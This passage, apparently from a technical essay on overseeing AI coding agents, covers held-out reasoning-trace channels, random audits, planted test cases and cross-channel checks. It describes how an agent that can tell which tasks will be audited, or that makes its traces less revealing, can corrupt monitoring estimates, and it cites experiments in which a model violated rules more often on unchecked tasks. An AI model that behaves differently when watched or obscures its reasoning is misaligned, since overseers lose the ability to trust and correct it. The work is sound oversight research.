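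The model also applies to training on a monitoring signal, which might lower the average bias but make the remaining faults harder to predict. In one numerical example, an overseer without a cap stops at an average bias of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, it accepts a standard deviation of 0.20 to lower the average bias to 0.28. Strong limits on what a system can do may therefore justify some loss of transparency. However, the overseer in the model knows how uncertain it is, while a company that has trained on its traces may not, because it may still be relying on the trace reader's rates from before the training.

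### The case for held-out channels

A held-out channel is one that the company reads but never uses to train or reward the agent. The usual proposal is to hold out the reasoning trace and reward only the final output. Korbak and colleagues explain that traces may then stay informative because training shapes them, much like the network's activations, only through their contribution to a good answer. The trace can therefore contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

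A held-out channel also helps the company interpret changes in the channels it uses for training. Suppose it rewards the agent for passing the action check, and the share of tasks that the check flags falls from 10.5% to 6.4%. If violations have fallen from 10% to 2.5%, the share of flagged traces should fall from 18% to 12%. If violations have stayed at 10% and the action check now misses more of them, the share of flagged traces should stay at 18%. This works only if the trace reader's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed.

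OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the reasoning trace. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders accidentally had access to the traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. After discussions with staff at both organisations, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability. OpenAI also reports monitorability results in its system cards, including results it added for earlier models. It has released test data and code that other developers can use, although some of its tests rely on restricted data.

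If the company holds out the trace, it can't train directly against a fault that only the trace reveals. Suppose that training on the trace reader's flags would either reduce violations from 10% to 2.5% or leave them at 10% and reduce the reader's sensitivity to 0.3. At the company's original costs, holding out the trace and investigating every flag costs 0.23 per task. After training, the cost would be 0.13 if behaviour improved and 0.47 if only the signal changed. Training on the trace would therefore be worthwhile if the chance that only the signal changed was below about 29%. The threshold should be lower if later versions of the agent would inherit the changed signal, since the higher cost would continue with them.

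Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that training on some aspects of a model's reasoning could substantially improve alignment, and they warn that an unconditional promise to preserve reasoning traces might rule this out. In their view, a developer might reasonably accept slightly less revealing traces in return for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. If traces deteriorate during training without such a benefit, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

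The company can often correct a fault without basing the reward on the trace. If the trace shows that the agent returns stored answers, the company could write a test that catches them and reward the agent for passing it. This would still put some evolutionary pressure on the traces, as Korbak and colleagues warn, but the reward would depend on what the program does, so the agent couldn't earn it just by rewording the trace.

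Pressure can also reach the trace through the output. The same weights usually produce both, so training the output to look good may make the trace look good too. If people see the trace while rating answers, their preferences about it can end up in the reward model. Penalizing long traces could lead the model to leave out important steps. Showing traces to users could help uncover problems, but it might also put pressure on the developer to make the traces look safe. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way. Holding a channel out of training removes the most direct pressure on it, but the company still has to check whether the channel works.

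### Training for informative traces

A rival proposal is to reward the agent for more revealing traces. Schulz argues that developers may have to intervene in training to keep traces monitorable, or train another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Leaving traces alone won't preserve them if they deteriorate even without direct pressure, as they did in some of Anwar and colleagues' experiments.

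Rewarding an agent for traces without flags discourages it from admitting violations. The bonus that Anwar and colleagues tested doesn't penalise admissions, but it worked less well when the task itself rewarded misleading the monitor.

Other measures would be riskier to reward. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility and coverage, which take few resources to measure, to track whether traces remain usable. Both are reasonable to measure, but rewarding them would bring back the multitask problem, because coverage can rise while the monitor's accuracy collapses, as it did in Anwar and colleagues' maths experiment.

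The company could train one copy of its agent with the informative-trace bonus and another only on outputs, then compare the two using evidence from outside the trace, such as hidden tests of the programs. It would need this outside evidence because the bonus turns the trace into a training signal, so the trace reader could no longer serve as a held-out check on whether the training had worked.

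## Random checks and tests of whether a channel still works

The company has to investigate some unflagged tasks as well to find out whether trace flags fell from 18% to 12% because behaviour improved or because traces became less revealing. It should pick these tasks at random, because any other method would rely on another signal whose rates may also have changed.

### Estimating a violation rate

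Suppose the company closely examines each task with probability e. To allow for the tasks it skips, it counts each violation it finds as 1/e violations. Its estimate of the violation rate over n tasks is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{B_i V_i}{e}$$

where B is 1 if the company checks the task and 0 if it doesn't, and V is 1 if the task is a violation. With e = 0.2, the company would check about 200 of 1,000 tasks and find about 20 violations. Each counts as five, so the estimate is 100 violations, or 10%.

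Each term is 1/e with probability pe and zero otherwise, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p}{n}\left(\frac{1}{e} - p\right)$$

For these numbers, the variance is 0.1 × (5 − 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.00049. The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 5.7% to 14.3%. Checking every task would reduce the standard error to about 1 point but require five times as many checks.

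The weights also let the company check some tasks more often than others. It already investigates all 120 flagged tasks in every 1,000, so a violation there counts once. If it also checks a random 100 of the 880 unflagged tasks, a violation there counts 8.8 times. If the agent's behaviour has improved, the 880 tasks contain about 2.5 violations, and the company will probably find none. If only the traces have changed, the 880 tasks contain about 70 violations, and the company will find about eight. The chance of finding three or more is 0.3% in the first case and 99% in the second, so the company can tell the two cases apart with 100 extra investigations, which it could not do by reading more traces.

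Rare violations require many more checks. If the company checks 200 tasks and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 checks without a violation. The estimate also leaves out any violations that a close examination can't find. If examiners miss a tenth of violations, the estimate will be a tenth too low on average.

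A check rate that is high enough to deter violations can be too low to measure them. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who pays an AI provider by results and can't see whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model. The customer can pay for a closer inspection on randomly chosen occasions. In theory, it can keep cutting its costs by inspecting less and less often while promising larger and larger payments after an inspection, so there is no best policy. The paper shows that a best policy does exist if the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, or if it never pays more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. Even if very rare inspections did keep the provider honest, the customer would learn little from them. For the company, checking one task in a thousand would give a standard error of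 32 points over 1,000 tasks.

### When the agent can tell which tasks will be checked

The estimate is right on average only if B and V are independent. If the company draws the tasks in advance, the agent decides what to do after the draw, so any hint of the result could affect its behaviour. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) point out in *Blindfold* that earlier work on random auditing usually assumed, without saying so, that the audited system couldn't observe the draw. They work out what happens if it can.

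Let μ₁ be the violation rate on checked tasks and μ₀ the rate on unchecked ones. The company's estimate averages μ₁, but the true rate is eμ₁ + (1 − e)μ₀. The estimate is therefore too low by

$$(1-e)(\mu_0 - \mu_1) \;\le\; (1-e)\,D$$

D measures how well the agent could tell checked tasks from unchecked ones before it acts. It is the largest difference between the two kinds of task in the probability of anything the agent might observe. If the tasks look the same, D is 0, and if the agent can always tell them apart, D is 1. The inequality holds because the agent's decision can depend only on what it observes and on chance, so its violation rates on checked and unchecked tasks can't differ by more than D. They differ by exactly D if the agent commits a violation exactly when its observations are more likely on an unchecked task. So the estimate is unbiased for every possible agent only if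 D is 0.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the agent knows that the company checks 20% of tasks and remembers every earlier check, as long as it can't predict whether the current task will be checked. The theorem also doesn't depend on the agent's motives, because the estimate is wrong whenever the agent acts differently on checked tasks.

Zhu and colleagues simulated the worst case. In 500 cases with e set to 0.2, an artificial agent received the result of each draw. It attempted violations in 79.2% of cases, but the estimate was zero, with a 95% upper limit of 6.1%. The researchers built this agent to exploit the draw, so the result doesn't show what a real model would do.

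They also tested GPT-4.1-mini on 560 pairs of tasks. A violation was a harmful action requested by text planted in the model's input. The same text told the model to hold back on checked tasks, which it could recognise. The model committed violations on 22.1% of unchecked tasks and 14.6% of checked ones. This gap was only 7.5 points even though D was 1, but it was enough to spoil the estimate. The researchers repeatedly drew 4,000 tasks from these results and calculated a 95% upper limit each time. The limit was at least as high as the rate on unchecked tasks in only 0.7% of repetitions, compared with 99.3% when the model couldn't recognise the checks.

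In a live run of 4,000 tasks, the upper limit on the violation rate was 19.0%, but the actual rate was 20.5%. In a matching run with hidden checks, the limit stayed above the actual rate throughout. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Zhu and colleagues chose the comparison after the run, and their preregistered test returned only its second-tier verdict.

These results don't show that a real model would exploit the draw without being told to. The researchers removed the instruction to hold back on a set of 136 pairs, chosen because the model was vulnerable to the planted text. The violation rate was 83.1% on unchecked tasks and 75.7% on checked ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A company could reasonably regard the danger as unproven for its own agent. It should still hide the draw if it can do so easily,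 because it can't tell from the checked tasks alone that anything is wrong.

### Why more checks don't help and later ones do

A company that doubts its estimate might check more tasks. If the agent can recognise the checks perfectly, the company would have to check 95% of tasks to guarantee an error below 5 points. Checking more tasks reduces the error, but it also narrows the interval around the wrong value, so the company becomes confident in a wrong answer sooner. Zhu and colleagues calculate that, with the gap of 7.5 points, the interval's upper limit should fall below the true rate after about 4,900 tasks if the company checks 5% of them, but after about 1,600 if it checks 20%.

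A better remedy is to draw the tasks after the agent has handed in its work, so the draw can't influence that work. The company in our example can do this because it judges violations from the finished program, and it can keep the program and the log for as long as it likes. The drawback is that the check comes too late to prevent any violation it finds.

Some checks have to come earlier because the evidence may not survive, for instance if privacy rules forbid storing it, or because the monitor may have to decide before an action whether to ask a person for approval. These checks should change nothing that the agent can observe before it acts. Alternatively, the monitor can decide at random, separately for each action, whether to check it, so that what the agent learned about earlier draws doesn't help it predict later ones. But this method estimates the share of actions that are violations,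 which falls if the agent takes more harmless actions, even if it commits just as many violations.

To find out whether its checks are hidden, the company could train a classifier to predict from the agent's observations which tasks will be checked. If half of the cases are checked and the classifier is right on a fraction a of all cases, then D is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60% would mean that D is at least 0.2, and with e = 0.2 the estimate could be 16 points too low. A classifier that does no better than chance is less informative, because a better one might succeed and because the agent can change what it observes by acting differently. In a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, the checks didn't change the monitor's decisions or the recorded part of its responses, but a classifier could still use a single observation to distinguish checked cases from unchecked ones, with D at least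 0.99.

If the design guarantees that D is at most some value δ, the company can correct for the leak by adding (1 − e)δ to its upper limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the checked tasks works with a smaller correction. At δ = 0.063 and e = 0.2, the correction is about 5 percentage points, which is tolerable for a company with violations on 10% of its tasks but far larger than a violation rate of 0.1%.

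### Planted cases

Random checks test the channels as well as the agent. Each violation they uncover is a real case with a known answer, so the company can look up whether the trace reader had flagged it. With the 20 violations found in 1,000 tasks, an estimated sensitivity of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.07. But if only one task in a thousand contained a violation, the company would have to check about 20,000 tasks to find 20.

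Planted cases let the company test a channel without waiting for violations to turn up. The company mixes tasks whose true state it already knows into the ordinary stream and counts how many of the planted violations the channel flags. With ten planted violations, the probability that the trace reader flags six or fewer is 0.013 if its sensitivity is still 0.9, and 0.989 if its sensitivity has dropped to 0.3. If the company initially thought these two sensitivities equally likely, then after seeing six or fewer flags it would put the probability of the drop at almost 99%.

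Ten cases are enough to notice a collapse but not a moderate decline:

| Result | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer flags out of 10 | 1.3% | 35% | 98.9% |
| 40 or fewer flags out of 50 | 2.5% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The company can estimate the false-alarm rate in the same way, by planting honest tasks, but small changes in the rate are hard to detect. In the earlier example, the difference between a rate of 10% and one of 9.3% greatly changed how the company interpreted its flags. Even a standard error of half that difference would require more than 7,000 honest tasks.

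Making good planted cases is harder than counting how many are flagged. The easiest method is to give the trace reader old traces from known violations. This shows whether the reader still works after a software update, for example, but it can't detect signal change because the traces come from the agent as it used to be. To detect that, the company needs new violations by the current agent. It could instruct the agent to cheat, but the instruction itself may change the trace, as it probably changed the activations that Kumar's probes read. Tasks with a tempting shortcut are better, if hidden tests can show afterwards whether the agent took it.

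Even then, the traces have to resemble those from real work. Suppose the trace reader catches 90% of violations when the agent suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't. If the agent suspects a test in 70% of the planted violations and 10% of the real ones, the company will measure a sensitivity of 72% when the true figure is 36%.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how far a system's conduct in tests can differ from its conduct in use:

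$$\left|\text{loss in tests} - \text{loss in use}\right| \;\le\; B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here B is the largest possible loss, Z is everything the system observes, and R is whether it is in a test or in real use. The mutual information is in nats. The system's actions depend on R only through Z, so they can't contain more information about R than Z does. An inequality like Pinsker's then uses this information to limit how much the actions can differ between tests and real use.

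The limit is loose, because observations that contain 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) of information about the setting still allow a difference of 14% of the maximum loss. To guarantee a difference of at most 1%, the company would have to keep the information below 0.00005 nats. Santos-Grueiro concedes that nobody can generally calculate the information in a long interaction.

The formula also needs two conditions that the theorem doesn't state. The same action must cause the same loss in both settings, and the two settings must be equally common. If tests made up 1% of cases and the system always recognised them, the information would be only 0.056 nats. The formula would then limit the difference to about a third of B, although the system could behave perfectly in every test and as badly as possible everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues give a version that allows for unequal shares:

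$$D \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2e(1-e)}}$$

This equals the square root in the other formula when the shares are equal, and it correctly allows D to be 1 when 1% of cases are in tests.

Making tests and real use look alike to a probe may not be enough either. Santos-Grueiro trained models to suppress the internal signals that separate two settings. In one experiment, a model agreed with a false claim when the prompt suggested that the user believed in a flat earth. As the training pressure increased, a probe's accuracy in telling the settings apart fell to about chance, but the model kept agreeing with the claim until the pressure was roughly twice as high. So a probe's failure to pick out planted cases doesn't show that they are realistic.

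### Disagreement between channels

A company that reads both channels on the same tasks already has some evidence of signal change, and it needs no extra investigations to get it. The two explanations for the drop in trace flags predict different patterns of agreement. The table assumes that the action check hasn't changed and that the channels are independent given the state:

| Flags per 1,000 tasks | Original | Behaviour change | Signal change in the trace |
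|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels | 58.5 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| Trace reader only | 121.5 | 101.6 | 97.5 |
| Action check only | 46.5 | 45.4 | 82.5 |
| Neither | 773.5 | 834.6 | 797.5 |

The trace reader flags 120 tasks in each of the last two columns. But if the traces have become less revealing, the number of tasks that only the action check flags rises from 46.5 to 82.5, because the trace reader now misses some violations that both channels used to flag.

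A combined score would hide this. If the company counted only the tasks with at least one flag, the total would fall from 226.5 to 202.5, which the company might take for a modest improvement. Gasser and colleagues object to single scores on similar grounds, since a system can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. They recommend several measures that constrain one another, each covering one aspect of the system.

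However, disagreement doesn't prove that the signal has changed. The last column would be the same if violations had fallen to 2.5% and the action check's false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 9.2%, perhaps because a new programming tool leaves odd-looking steps in the log. The company can tell these explanations apart by investigating a few tasks that only the action check flagged. About half of those tasks are violations if the traces have changed, compared with fewer than 2% if the action check has become less accurate. Even five investigations would be useful, because if the traces had changed, there would be only a 3% chance of finding no violations.

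With a third channel, the company could in principle work out the violation rate and each channel's sensitivity and false-alarm rate without investigating anything. That makes seven unknowns, and three yes-or-no channels give seven independent frequencies, because their results can combine in eight ways and the eight frequencies must sum to one. But the calculation assumes that the channels' results are independent of each other once we know whether a violation occurred. If one change in the agent weakens all three channels together, they will continue to agree and the calculated rates will be wrong. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that the channels work, particularly if they all depend on what the agent writes.

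### When to retest and when a measure should expire

The company should retest its channels whenever it installs a new version of the agent, rewrites the agent's instructions or starts using the readings in a new way. It should also retest at regular intervals, because the mix of tasks can drift without anyone deciding to change it.

Suppose a test with ten planted violations costs 10 units, and each task brings a 1-in-100,000 chance that the trace reader's sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.3. At the company's original costs, it loses 0.165 units on each task until it notices the drop and switches to the action check. If it tests every T tasks, a drop goes unnoticed for T/2 tasks on average, so the expected cost per task is

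$$\frac{10}{T} + 0.00001 \times 0.165 \times \frac{T}{2}$$

This is lowest when T is about 3,500. If a drop were ten times as likely, the best interval would shrink only to about 1,100 tasks, so the company needs only a rough estimate of the risk.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A channel that still works fails the ten-case test 1.3% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure over 100 tests is 72%. The company should repeat a failed test with new cases before it replaces the channel. For random checks, Zhu and colleagues use confidence limits that hold at every sample size at once, so the company can look at the estimate after each check without raising the overall risk of error.

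Practice is less settled than these calculations might suggest. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the best practices, validated methods and even the terminology for monitoring AI systems after release as "nascent". The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Its open questions include how often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation.

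Rao and colleagues also identify a lack of reliable ground-truth data. Correct labels from real use are often late, expensive or unavailable, and without them an evaluator may have nothing to compare a system's output with. Random checks and planted cases produce such labels, but they need skilled people, whom the participants found hard to hire. Drift was also hard to detect. One participant asked how linking monitoring more closely to intervention would affect the measurement of drift, a question close to the problem of adaptation. Rao and colleagues also mention systems that seem to behave differently when monitored, but they collected concerns and didn't measure how common such behaviour is. Their workshops took place in April and May 2025 and their literature search ended that June, so the report may understate what developers do now.

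Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, under which a benchmark becomes invalid unless somebody periodically shows that it still measures what it should. They also propose regular independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives. Their warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that real results don't match. The company would see the last of these signs if flags fell by a third while customers reported as many faulty programs as before.

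They justify expiry dates by arguing that every measure decays under enough pressure. This is too strong, because running the agent's programs on new inputs may stay informative for much longer than reading its traces. Expiry dates are still useful without that claim, because they require somebody to find evidence for a figure, such as a sensitivity of 0.9, in order to keep using it. Otherwise the figure stays in the company's table until somebody finds evidence against it, and an undetected signal change produces very little evidence.

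Gasser and colleagues see a precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, which they say requires an advance plan for how a system will change after release and how each change will be validated. A company could write a similar plan for its monitor, stating which events would invalidate the monitor's current rates and which test would restore them.

The plan also has to specify what the company should do between expiry and the next test. If the trace reader's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 and violations still make up 10% of tasks, an unflagged task has between a 1.2% and an 8% chance of being a violation. At its original costs, the company would not investigate the task at either probability. For work where a miss costs 20, an investigation is justified at 8% but not at 1.2%, so the company should investigate unflagged tasks of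 that kind until it retests the trace reader.
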